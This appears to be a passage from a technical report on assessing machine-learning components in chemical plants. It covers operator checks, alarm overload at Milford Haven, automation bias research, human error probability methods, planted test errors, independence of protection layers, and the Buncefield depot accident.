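The check should therefore include at least one measurement that the model doesn't use. For the drum, it could be a mechanical pressure gauge with its own connection to the vessel, or a technician's report on the position of the gas valve. A maintenance engineer who reviews pipe photographs needs a way to inspect the side that the drone didn't photograph. If the only evidence is the model's own input, the person can still catch an absurd output, but not a plausible one based on bad data.

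Good information also shortens the diagnosis. The council expects the early-warning component to give the location and severity of the abnormality and the variables connected with it. In its example, the component was trained only on normal operation, so it can detect a departure from normal but not identify the cause. When the gas valve sticks, pressure rises and the flow to the next unit falls. Even if the component correctly lists both changes, the operator still has to work out that the valve caused them. The eight minutes in the table should come from a trial that uses the real screen and includes an output naming the wrong part of the plant.

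### A way to act by hand

The council's Class 2 involves "application of alternative systems" as well as human confirmation. The assessor should establish what those systems are and whether they work without the component.

For the drum, the alternative is a feed valve that an operator can close by hand. The valve must move, the operator must be able to reach it, and a fault in the computer or cable used for the warning must not also disable the valve. If the operator closes it from the control room, the command should bypass the software that selects the operating settings, which may otherwise reopen the valve.

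A check in the field can also put someone in danger. According to the British Standards Institution edition, assessors should allow for the extra people who may enter an area to investigate an abnormal situation while the hazardous event builds up. An early warning causes this kind of visit. If nobody is normally near the drum, a technician sent to look at the valve may be the only person a rupture could kill. The assessor has to include that person when rating severity, and the owner should prefer a camera or remote gauge where one would give the same information.

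Maintenance gives people more time but not always more ways to act. Suppose an engineer doubts a prediction that a pipe's wall is thick enough and orders an ultrasonic measurement, which shows that the wall is dangerously thin. If the plant can isolate the pipe, the engineer can have it replaced within days. But if replacement requires a full shutdown and the next one is ten months away, the engineer can't remove the danger sooner without stopping production.

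### Alarm overload at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. The accident, which did not involve machine learning, began hours earlier when a lightning storm disrupted the plant. Liquid later overfilled a drum meant to catch it before gas went to the flare, and escaped through a broken pipe.

In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, reports that a control valve was shut when the control system showed it as open, so an operator who checked only the screen would have accepted the false reading. The control-room graphics also gave no adequate overview of the process, and too many alarms made the operators' response less effective.

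Accounts usually say that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. If they shared the alarms equally, each had one about every five seconds, which is too little time to read most alarms properly, let alone diagnose a fault.

Two widely used guides to alarm systems give limits on alarm rates. EEMUA 191, from an association of industrial plant users, treats less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes as very likely acceptable in steady operation, and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. In the ten minutes after a major upset, up to ten alarms should be manageable, while more than 100 are definitely excessive. ISA-18.2, an American standard, treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood. At Milford Haven, each operator's share was about 125 alarms in ten minutes.

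Simply adding early-warning alerts to this count would be too lenient, because such an alert can take much longer to investigate than an ordinary alarm. Suppose one operator looks after 30 pieces of equipment, and each produces one false early warning a day. That is just over one alert an hour, far below the EEMUA limit. But if each takes eight minutes to investigate, the 30 alerts take four hours a day, so the operator on duty spends one sixth of the time on false alerts.

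A genuine warning that arrives during one of these checks waits four minutes on average if the operator finishes the current check first. The drum has only one minute to spare. In this example, false alerts alone could make the operator late for about one genuine warning in seven, since the wait is longer than a minute in seven of every eight such cases:

(1/6) × (7/8) ≈ 0.15

That is already worse than the one-in-ten failure rate that LOPA usually assumes for the whole response.

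The council normally rates false alerts only for performance. It accepts some of them but warns that too many would create intolerable amounts of checking and downtime. The drum example shows why an owner may also need to limit false alerts for safety. This limit should cover all the components that report to the same operator, although the guideline assesses each component separately.

Designers can reduce the operator's load by comparing the ML component with another system and involving a person only when the two disagree. The council mentions such a rule, with automatic operation when the results agree, as an example of how designers might combine components. This saves time, but if both systems give the same wrong result, perhaps because they share a sensor, nobody checks it. The arrangement is class 1 for those cases.

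The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Milford Haven incident summary* recommends limiting the number of alarms to what the control-room operator can effectively monitor and documenting the necessary response to each one. An early warning also needs a written response, which should be more specific than "Check the drum" and tell the operator what to measure and by when to act.

### Authority to stop production

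The Health and Safety Executive also lists attempts to keep the unit at Milford Haven running when the operators should have shut it down. More time or a better screen doesn't solve this problem if operators believe they need permission to shut down, or expect blame for a shutdown that turns out to be unnecessary.

An ML component can make the choice harder because the warning may be false, while the cost of a shutdown is certain and immediate. One plant owner told the council that an interruption caused by AI defects would bring "huge loss". An operator who has heard the same from management will probably want more evidence before acting on an alert, and gathering it takes time.

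The drum allows three minutes for the decision. If the operator first has to wake a manager and the call takes six, the time needed rises to 27 minutes and the check fails. The owner can avoid the call by authorising the operator in writing to cut the feed, and the time calculation shows how long the operator may wait before doing so:

latest time to act = 25 − 4 − 3 − 5 = 13 minutes after the warning

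The three deductions are the time to close the valve, the time for the process to react, and the margin. The written response can then be specific. The operator compares the drum's local gauge with the screen, asks the technician for a report on the gas valve, and cuts the feed after 13 minutes unless both checks show that the drum is safe. The operator also cuts the feed if the technician hasn't answered by then.

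## Estimating how often operators notice a wrong output

The drum's operator may still accept a wrong output despite having enough time, a separate pressure gauge and written permission to cut the feed. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely on an automated output, or on the absence of one, without enough independent checking. To count the operator as a safeguard, an assessor has to estimate the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects before they do harm.

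### Wrong advice and wrong silence

Stein (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on AI in nuclear safety reviews. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice even though other evidence contradicts it. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system gave no alert.

Suppose the early-warning component attributes a rising pressure reading at the drum to a faulty sensor. If the operator believes this and leaves the feed running even though the mechanical gauge shows that the rise is real, that is an error of commission. If the component instead reports nothing and the operator never looks at the gauge, that is an error of omission.

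Omission is harder to guard against than a false warning. If the component gives a false warning about the gas valve, a technician checks the valve and finds it healthy. But if it wrongly reports "normal", or labels a corroded pipe "inspection not required", operators have no particular reason to check.

A single catch rate can hide this difference. Suppose a component produces 50 wrong outputs, of which 45 are false warnings and five are missed abnormalities. If operators reject all the false warnings but notice none of the missed abnormalities, their catch rate is still 90%. The assessor therefore needs a separate estimate for each dangerous error, just as the plant-safety guideline sets a separate AISL for each.

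### Why people stop checking

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including checking that the automation works. Even a motivated person can't stay effective for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information than a person, the person can hardly verify that decision in real time. An operator can't mentally repeat an analysis of 50 sensor readings, and can at best judge whether the result looks plausible.

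Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), attributed automation bias to how operators divide their attention. An operator with several jobs gives less attention to the one that seems to need it least, and a component that has been right for months seems to need little. They found the effect in experts as well as novices, and concluded that instructions to be careful do not prevent it.

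It is fairly reasonable for operators to check less when mistakes are rare. Suppose a component produces 1,000 outputs a year and a proper check takes eight minutes, so checking them all takes about 133 hours. If 50 outputs are wrong, the operators find one mistake for every 2.7 hours of work. If only five are wrong, they find one every 27 hours, and most operators will never have seen one. Stein calls the resulting habit "learned carelessness".

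The effort needed to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. Plant operators may face a similar difference in effort if they can accept a "normal" output with one click but have to send a technician outside at night to check it.

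The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes earlier evidence as inconsistent and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a maintenance engineer with a week to decide will check more carefully than an operator with ten minutes. Stein argues that slow work has its own risks, because people get used to reliable software over months and each reviewer may assume that someone else has checked.

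An assessor can't rely on operators' predictions of how they would behave. In a flight-simulator experiment that Stein recounts, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not.

### Chemical-plant simulators

The experiments that most closely resemble work in a refinery control room come from Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems, an EU-funded research project. Its researchers built a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, and gave some participants an AI system that detects faults and recommends a response.

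In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, into four equal groups. The first had no special support, the second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had procedures on a screen, and the fourth had all of this plus the AI system. Every group faced three faults: a failed pressure control on a methanol tank, a failed nitrogen supply to the same tank, and a cooling failure that could overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms.

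In the two tank faults, participants who had the AI system reacted sooner and restored the pressure faster than those who had only filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. But the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly in any of the three scenarios, and in the cooling failure the AI system had little measurable effect. Filtering the alarms, a much simpler measure, was associated with fewer errors in that scenario.

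Amazu and colleagues analyzed only 21 to 23 people per group, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also made 31 comparisons between the groups with and without filtered alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two "significant" differences.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the project, looked at what participants understood, comparing 23 volunteers without the AI system and 25 with it. With the system, the average time before participants switched to manual control fell from 276 seconds to 107 for the pressure-control fault and from 267 seconds to 63 for the nitrogen fault. A gain of nearly three minutes would make a large difference in the drum's time calculation.

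However, participants with the AI system scored lower when the researchers asked them during the scenario about the state of the plant and what would happen next. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that these participants may have relied too much on the system, and that those who worked through the ordinary procedures were slower but understood the situation better. In a questionnaire after each scenario, the two groups rated their own awareness about the same, which suggests that participants with the AI system didn't notice they understood less and so had no reason to check more.

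The experiment did not measure whether participants would reject bad advice. In the nitrogen scenario, the AI system at first identified the wrong fault, then reassessed the data after ten seconds and corrected itself, so participants did not have to. The system also had a built-in filter that accepted a value from its learned part only if the value fell within a range calculated by a model that engineers had built from physical equations. Values outside that range would never have reached the operator. In the pressure-control scenario, the range for the nitrogen flow was 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the learned part produced a value of 5.6.

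*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 47 participants on the same simulator. The three papers probably share many participants, so they should not count as three independent confirmations.

Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used software that helped them choose the right procedure for an abnormal situation in a nuclear plant. Errors and decision time each fell by 25%. The nuclear field has since developed much better diagnostic models, but Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, find that researchers have said little about how to present the results to operators.

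### Experiments with wrong advice

The assessor has to look mainly to medicine for evidence on wrong advice. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed vital signs and laboratory results for ten patients and rated, from 0 to 10, how worried they were that each patient would need emergency care. In some cases they worked without AI, and in others they saw a predicted probability of an emergency, notes that highlighted relevant data, or both.

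More accurate predictions improved the participants' performance by 50% to 60%, but performance fell by more than 100% when the prediction was most wrong. These percentages describe changes in a score based on the worry ratings, so an assessor can't convert them into a catch rate.

The notes had little effect, and participants followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, even when the notes highlighted data that contradicted it. Stein reports a similar result from a study in which clinicians diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also gave explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, which was not a statistically significant improvement over biased AI without explanations.

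This is relevant to the early-warning component, which lists the variables connected with an abnormality. If it correctly reports falling flow but identifies the wrong valve as the cause, operators may be more likely to believe the wrong cause because the flow report is correct.

Some experiments suggest that most people resist bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets and members of the public first made an identification. Except in a control condition, they then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation ranged from 3.9% to 9.0% across groups. Stein gives a similar range, 6% to 11%, for how often clinicians in studies replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one after seeing automated advice.

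These figures do not support a catch rate of 90%. The clinical figures cover only people who had the right answer before they saw the advice, so they don't apply to an operator who has not yet formed a view or has made the same mistake as the component. The experiment with the cadets did not measure omission, because it tested only whether people followed incorrect recommendations.

The choice of participants is another reason for doubt. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a realistic version of their own job. Experienced operators at a familiar plant may therefore do better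 than students.

Operators might also do worse in a plant than participants do in an experiment, because an operator may go a year without seeing a wrong output. A participant may see several within an hour and knows that someone is watching. Laboratory estimates of how often people notice wrong outputs could therefore be too high or too low for a plant, and an assessor has no good way to correct them without data from that plant.

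### Estimating a human error probability

Human reliability analysis is a branch of safety engineering, developed largely in the nuclear industry, that estimates how often people fail at a task. LOPA uses a very simple estimate of this kind, a 0.1 probability that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) lists this figure alongside a 0.01 probability of error by a trained person who is not under stress.

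More detailed methods start from a base probability and multiply it by factors for the conditions:

P(error) = base × time × stress × training × interface

One of these methods is SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005. It sets the base for diagnosing a problem at 0.01. High stress multiplies this by 2, a high level of training by 0.5, and a poor interface by 10. If there is enough time, the time factor is 1. For an operator at the drum with a poor screen, the result matches the usual LOPA value:

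0.01 × 1 × 2 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1

But a component that reports "normal" while the pressure is rising is worse than a poor interface. SPAR-H has a separate factor of 50 for missing or misleading indications. With that factor, the operator fails half the time:

0.01 × 1 × 2 × 0.5 × 50 = 0.5

Now suppose the time is also barely adequate, which multiplies the probability by another 10. The product would be 5, and a probability can't exceed 1. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore applies a correction, where b is the base and m is the product of all the factors:

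P(error) = (b × m) / (b × (m − 1) + 1)

Here b is 0.01 and m is 500, so the operator fails about 83% of the time. Choosing between "poor" and "misleading" changes the result far more than any choice about stress or training. An assessor should therefore do the calculation once for a correct output and once for a wrong one, since the same operator sees a different screen in each case.

SPAR-H has no factor for an operator's trust in a component that has been right 500 times in a row. IDHEAS-Data, a newer collection of human error data from the same regulator, covers 20 factors, including how transparent the instruments and controls are to staff. That factor is more relevant, but it doesn't measure learned trust.

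Another approach is to treat the operator as a checker. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published for the US nuclear regulator in 1983, gives the probability that a person checking someone else's work will miss an error.

| Kind of check | Probability of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Routine check without written materials | 0.2 |
| Routine check with written materials, such as a checklist | 0.1 |
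| One-off check, with something that alerts the checker | 0.05 |
| Check that requires active participation, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 |

Swain and Guttmann allowed for each of these values to be up to five times too high or too low, so the 0.1 for a check with a list could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.5.

Applying the table to a person who checks a model is an extrapolation. The values describe tasks such as confirming that a colleague left a valve in the right position, where the checker knows the right position and the mistakes colleagues tend to make. An operator who checks an anomaly score often has no known correct value to compare it with, and a model can fail in ways that no colleague would. People also judge how much to trust a colleague from working with them for a long time and from visible signs such as hesitation, whereas a model's output may look the same whether it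 is right or wrong.

The ranking of the values is probably more useful than the values themselves. THERP gives a much lower probability of missing an error to a checker who takes a measurement than to one who only looks. This supports requiring the operator to read the drum's separate gauge before confirming an output, even if nobody can say the failure rate will be 0.01.

### The effect of a better model

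Plant owners naturally respond to wrong outputs by improving the model. This reduces the number of mistakes, but it also gives operators less practice at finding them and less reason to look. The number of wrong outputs that get through depends on both:

wrong outputs that get through = wrong outputs × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rates in this example are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

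| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 40% |
| Wrong outputs that get through | 5 | 3 |

The better model makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the number that operators fail to catch falls only from five to three. If every mistake is equally harmful, this reduces the harm by 40%.

If the assessor keeps the old catch rate of 90% for the better model, the calculation gives 0.5 wrong outputs instead of three, which is too low by a factor of six. This happens even though the model's accuracy and the old catch rate were both correct when measured.

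A smaller improvement in the model's accuracy can make the plant less safe. Suppose the new model halves the mistakes to 25 per 1,000. Operators then have to catch at least 80% of them to keep the number that get through from rising above five. If they catch only 70%, the number rises to 7.5.

Even if operators caught none of the better model's mistakes, five would get through, as many as with the old model and a 90% catch rate, so this is no reason to prefer a less accurate model. An owner who can tolerate five mistakes may not need to rely on the operator at all, which is better than depending on a person to stay alert.

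Research on learned trust supports the direction of the change in this example, but not its size. The change could be larger than expected because the remaining mistakes may also be the hardest to spot. Improving a model tends to remove obvious errors first, such as a warning that contradicts every other instrument. If the remaining errors occur mainly in unusual conditions, operators will also be less familiar with those conditions.

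### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

One remedy is to have operators form their own view before seeing the component's output. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other designs that make people think before they accept advice. Their 199 online participants chose healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

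The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a task very different from control-room work. Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* committed to an answer first, and some still switched to a wrong one, so committing first doesn't appear to be a complete solution.

It is awkward to have operators record their own view before they see an early warning, because the warning is what prompts the check. The component can still withhold its diagnosis at first. The first screen could name only the drum, and the operator would record the local gauge reading and the likely cause there. The second screen would then show the diagnosis. If recording a view takes two minutes, the assessor has to add them to the drum's time calculation, which had only one minute to spare.

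When the component gives no warning, there is no first screen. The plant can instead schedule an independent reading of the gauge, perhaps once a shift, regardless of what the component reports. This would not catch a fast pressure rise between readings, but it could reveal a gas valve that has been slowing for days.

### Displaying uncertainty

Another option is to display the component's confidence. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), with 30 pilots who used a decision aid for aircraft icing. Some pilots learned only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group had fewer stalls and more often reversed their response when it was making things worse. This is better evidence for a plant than an online experiment, because the pilots had to manage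 a developing problem in a simulator.

The benefit of displaying a model's confidence depends on whether that confidence is accurate. About nine in ten outputs shown with 90% confidence should be correct, and the developer can test this on past data. The test provides little evidence about conditions missing from those data. A model trained without examples of the drum's gas valve sticking may be wrong and show 99% confidence when the valve sticks, and the display will then make the operator more likely to accept the mistake.

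In the Ohio State experiment, a prominent red bar had more influence than the notes beside it, so a small confidence figure under a large "NORMAL" may have little effect. It would be better to replace "normal" with "cannot judge" when confidence is low or the data look unfamiliar, and to give operators a separate written procedure for responding to that message.

### Planting test errors

The owner can also insert wrong outputs on purpose and see whether operators catch them. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags.

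In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced failures of the software during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. Stein similarly concludes that in aviation, experiencing deliberate failures works better than only being warned that failures can happen, although it does not eliminate the bias.

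Unlike the other remedies, planted errors let the owner measure the catch rate, because the owner knows the right answer from the start. In normal operation, the owner learns about an uncaught mistake only if something later reveals it.

Suppose a plant inserts 20 errors in a year and operators catch 18. The observed rate is 90%, but the sample is small. A true rate of 72% would still produce a result at least this good about one time in 20. A cautious assessor would therefore use a failure probability of 0.28, not 0.1. If that value applied to the operator in the drum's LOPA, the interlock's PFD could be at most about 0.018, compared with 0.05 before:

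0.000005 / (0.1 × 0.28 × 0.01) ≈ 0.018

The interlock would still need only SIL 1, but the owner would have much less room for a poorly maintained one.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. If they are all false warnings, the test doesn't measure omission, so the set should include cases in which the component reports "normal" and another instrument shows otherwise. Planted errors should also be rare. With five real mistakes in 1,000 outputs, adding 20 makes errors five times as common, and the operators may become more alert than usual. If the owner later stops planting errors, the measured rate may no longer apply.

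A test must never create real danger, so it should hide no real alarms, and the system should reveal each planted error before the operator changes anything on the equipment. The most dangerous scenarios should be tested only in a simulator. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a simulator set-up for electricity grids, with experienced staff in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States.

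The owner also has to decide what happens to an operator who misses a planted error. Stein cites experiments in which people made fewer errors of both kinds when they felt personally accountable for the result, while having to follow a procedure did not protect them in the same way. Punishment could have the opposite effect if operators start reporting every output as doubtful to avoid blame. The owner should also record how often operators reject correct outputs, because each unnecessary rejection takes time away from the next real warning.

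## Deciding which layers must be independent of the model

A plant can still be safe when an operator lets half of a model's wrong outputs through, as long as another safeguard stops each one that gets through in time. That safeguard has to work when the model is wrong and the operator has accepted its output. The assessor therefore needs to know what each safeguard shares with the ML component, the operator and the other safeguards.

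### Correcting the output or protecting the plant

The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes distinguishes two kinds of conventional safeguard. An external safety mechanism corrects the ML component's output before it reaches the plant, for example when the output leaves a set range or contradicts another system. An independent safety-related system, such as the drum's interlock, protects the equipment whatever the ML-based system does.

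Suppose an optimisation component recommends a feed rate that sends gas into the drum faster than the outlet valve can release it. An external mechanism could cap the rate to suit the valve's capacity before anything in the plant changes. If the cap fails, the pressure rises and the interlock closes the feed at 13 bar. If the outlet valve sticks while the feed rate is normal, only the interlock can help, because there is no bad output to correct.

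| | External safety mechanism | Independent safety-related system |
|---|---|---|
| What it monitors | The ML component's output | The state of the equipment |
| What it does | Limits, overwrites or stops the output | Brings the equipment to a safe state |
| What the owner must show | A design based on a SIL assessment, continuous operation and, for software, independence from the ML component | Reliability, by functional-safety methods |
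| What credit it earns | AISL one step lower | A lower severity rating, and sometimes no safety demand on the ML component |

In the council's diagram, the ML component and the two safeguards each have their own input. Without a separate input, an external mechanism may be useless. If a faulty flow reading leads the component to recommend too much feed, a cap calculated from the same reading will let the recommendation pass.

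The cap is also hard to set well. ISO and IEC discuss such limits in TR 5469, a January 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If the limits are too tight, the ML component can do little more than repeat them, and the owner gains nothing from it. Fixed output limits also tend not to suit equipment that responds with a delay.

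The drum has such a delay, because gas in the feed line keeps arriving for about three minutes after the feed valve closes. If the pressure is rising by 0.25 bar a minute when the interlock acts at 13 bar, it may reach 13.75 bar, which the drum can hold. If the component has chosen a feed rate that triples the rate of rise, the pressure may reach 15.25 bar, which is above the design limit. The interlock works correctly in both cases, but its designer assumed a slower rise than in the second. The assessor should therefore check the interlock against the most extreme settings that the component can choose.

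A better limit takes the speed of the change into account. For a pressure p that must stay below 13 bar, the rule could be:

dp/dt ≤ k × (13 − p)

With k at 0.25 per minute, the pressure may rise by 0.75 bar a minute at 10 bar but only by 0.25 at 12 bar. The permitted rate falls to zero as the pressure approaches 13 bar, so the pressure never crosses that limit as long as the rule is followed. Control engineers call this a barrier function. It works only if the mechanism can act quickly enough to enforce the rule, so the calculation for the drum must include the gas already in the line.

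Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make a broader argument for relying on conventional safeguards in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence in a system, and that nobody understands how an ML component works well enough to justify the remaining confidence. They propose trusting the component as little as possible and guarding it with simpler systems that engineers understand.

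Plant owners are in a good position to do this. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, a guard for a self-driving car may itself need machine learning to recognise other vehicles, whereas the drum's guard needs only a pressure sensor. Pipe-image diagnosis is more like the car, because no simple rule can detect from a photograph that the component has missed corrosion. Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC keep human inspection patrols alongside their image system, so inspectors may still find a pipe that the component wrongly passed.

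### A model with no safety demand

Independent protection can remove the safety demand on a model. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, includes an example among its seven cases, Yokogawa Electric's system for catalysts. A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction and gradually loses its effect. The ML component assesses whether the catalyst has deteriorated from data such as reactor temperature, pressure and feed composition, and a maintenance engineer uses the result to plan its replacement. Engineers previously relied on impurity levels and experience, so planning ahead was difficult. Replacing a catalyst means stopping the plant, and better planning shortens the shutdown.

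The assessment has performance targets, such as keeping classification errors within a certain level, but its entry for risk avoidance is blank. In its guideline, the council explains that it assumes equipment-deterioration diagnosis serves only to make maintenance more efficient and that a completely separate system detects impending failures. The owner therefore sets no AISL at all, not even AISL 0, which would still require ordinary quality control for risk avoidance.

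In the council's example, vibration sensors had always revealed a failing agitator, a machine that stirs the contents of a tank, several weeks before it broke down. Machine learning found a change in the vibration pattern about four months before the breakdown. If the machine-learning component misses that change, the owner has less time to order parts, but the existing protection still gives its warning.

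An assessor can test the claim that a machine-learning component has no safety role by comparing the plant with and without it. If a wrong output leaves the plant no less safe than it was before the component was installed, the plant does not rely on the component for safety. The component and the existing protection can then share a sensor. A failed vibration sensor, for example, would have disabled the existing protection anyway, and the assessor is not counting the component as a second layer of protection.

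The argument fails if the owner changes the old protection or relies on it less. Operators often raise a reactor's temperature to compensate for an ageing catalyst, which can bring the reaction closer to running out of control. If a wrong output leads them to keep using an old catalyst for longer, the reactor's high-temperature interlock has to cover the hotter conditions. An owner who can't show that it does has no basis for leaving the entry blank. The council warns that similar systems may still need a risk-avoidance level, and the owner must decide this for each application.

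### Why a second model earns no credit

An owner might add a second model to catch what the first one misses. Suppose the drum has two early-warning models that each miss 10% of abnormalities. If their mistakes were independent, only 1% of abnormalities would get past both, and the second model would justify a risk reduction factor of ten in the LOPA.

However, models trained on records from the same plant are likely to fail in the same situations. For example, two models might each miss 100 of 1,000 abnormalities. If 60 of these occur in conditions that neither set of training data contains, both models may miss all 60. The pair then misses at least 6% of abnormalities, six times the 1% calculated by multiplying their miss rates.

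The council gives no credit for this kind of redundancy, but ISO/IEC TR 5469 is more permissive. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition lets developers rely on redundant models if they can argue, with support from tests and simulation, that the models have no common cause of failure. It suggests making the models differ, for example by using separate development teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors.

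These measures should reduce the number of shared mistakes, but it is hard to show by how much. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that the pair misses no more than 1% of abnormalities, the developers would need 299 abnormalities in a row without a shared miss:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

A refinery is unlikely to have records of 299 sticking valves on one drum. A simulator can generate them, but the developers then have to trust it in conditions for which they have no real data. Models have improved greatly since the council took its position in 2021, but a better model doesn't give the owner more real abnormalities to test it on. The owner would probably do better to spend the money on a second pressure sensor with a fixed trip point.

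### Testing for independence

To check whether a safeguard is independent of the model, the assessor should look for anything whose failure could both disable the safeguard and produce or hide a wrong output.

| Shared element | How one fault could defeat both | What the drum needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A blocked connection gives the model and the interlock the same low pressure reading | A separate sensor with its own connection to the vessel |
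| Logic | A controller fault drives up the feed and prevents the trip | A separate computer or relay for the interlock |
| Valves | The control valve sticks open, and the interlock relies on closing it | A separate shut-off valve |
| Power and air | A supply failure disables the screens and the shut-off valve | A valve that a spring closes when the supply fails |
| Networks | Software that can change feed rates can also change the trip point | No write access from the ML-based system to the interlock |
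| Maintenance | A technician calibrates both sensors against the same faulty gauge | Different reference gauges, and preferably different days |
| People | The operator who accepted the wrong output also has to respond to the alarm | Another person, or a safeguard that needs nobody |

Drawings will show most of these connections, but not all. For example, the early-warning component might wrongly attribute a high pressure reading to a faulty sensor, and an operator who believes this might bypass the interlock to avoid an unnecessary shutdown. One wrong output would then have disabled the interlock, even though it has its own sensor, computer and valve. The owner should therefore require a measurement from outside the ML-based system, and a second person's approval, before anyone uses the bypass.

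The trip point needs similar protection. If the optimisation component keeps recommending pressures near 12 bar, the alarm will sound often, and someone may suggest raising both the alarm and the trip by half a bar. The new limits would then be based partly on the model's recommendations. The engineers who calculated what the drum can withstand should review any such change.

Engineers can test whether an interlock is independent of the ML-based system by disconnecting that system during a planned shutdown, simulating a high pressure at the interlock's sensor and checking that the shut-off valve closes. They can then reconnect the system, have it send its most extreme settings and repeat the test.

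IEC 61511 already requires much of this separation for ordinary control systems. Unless the owner builds the basic control system to the standard's safety requirements, it must be separate from the safety system and independent enough that a control fault cannot compromise a safety function. If the failure of a sensor or valve would both upset control and disable the safety function, the two systems may share that device only if an analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable.

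The standard also lets the owner claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a protective function in an ordinary control system. If a fault in the control system started the event, the owner may count only one such function, and that function must be independent of the fault. When an optimisation component sends its settings through the control system, an alarm in the same system may therefore be the only protective function there that the owner can count.

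### The independent switch at Buncefield

On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. The vapour formed a large cloud and exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The accident began with a wrong reading that looked normal, although it did not involve machine learning.

A gauge measured the level in the tank while a pipeline filled it. Shortly after three in the morning the gauge stuck, and the screen showed a constant level while the real level kept rising. The control system's high-level alarms used the same gauge, so they did not sound. A single fault had disabled both the reading and the alarms, and for about two and a half hours nothing on the screen showed the operators that the tank was close to overflowing.

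The depot also had a high-level switch, with its own sensor independent of the gauge, that should have closed the inlet and sounded an alarm. It failed too. British investigators found that the switch's test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The switch didn't work without the padlock, but the people who installed and operated the switch did not understand what the padlock was for.

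Separating the sensors therefore gave no protection, because nobody had made sure that the second one worked. A safeguard in a LOPA needs evidence of both its independence and its PFD. After each test of the drum's interlock, a second person should confirm that the sensor, the logic and the valve are back in service.

The investigators also found that the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about 50 times a year. LOPA studies often assume that a control instrument fails about once in ten years, which would have underestimated this gauge's failure rate by a factor of 500. Dangerous events were less frequent than 50 a year because a gauge can stick when the tank is not nearly full. An assessor should still compare any assumed failure rate with the plant's own maintenance records, and should check the assumed number of wrong outputs from a model against plant records too.

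### An alarm is only as independent as the person who answers it

The council lists "interlocks, alarm systems, etc." as examples of independent safety-related systems. Its summary of practical cases lists an alert system and a shutdown system as the independent protection for an early-warning system from the engineering company Chiyoda and the refiner Seibu Oil.

The alarm does not fit the council's definition because it protects nothing until an operator acts. The drum's alarm can have its own sensor, power supply and horn, but the operator who answers it may be the one who accepted the wrong feed rate a few minutes earlier.

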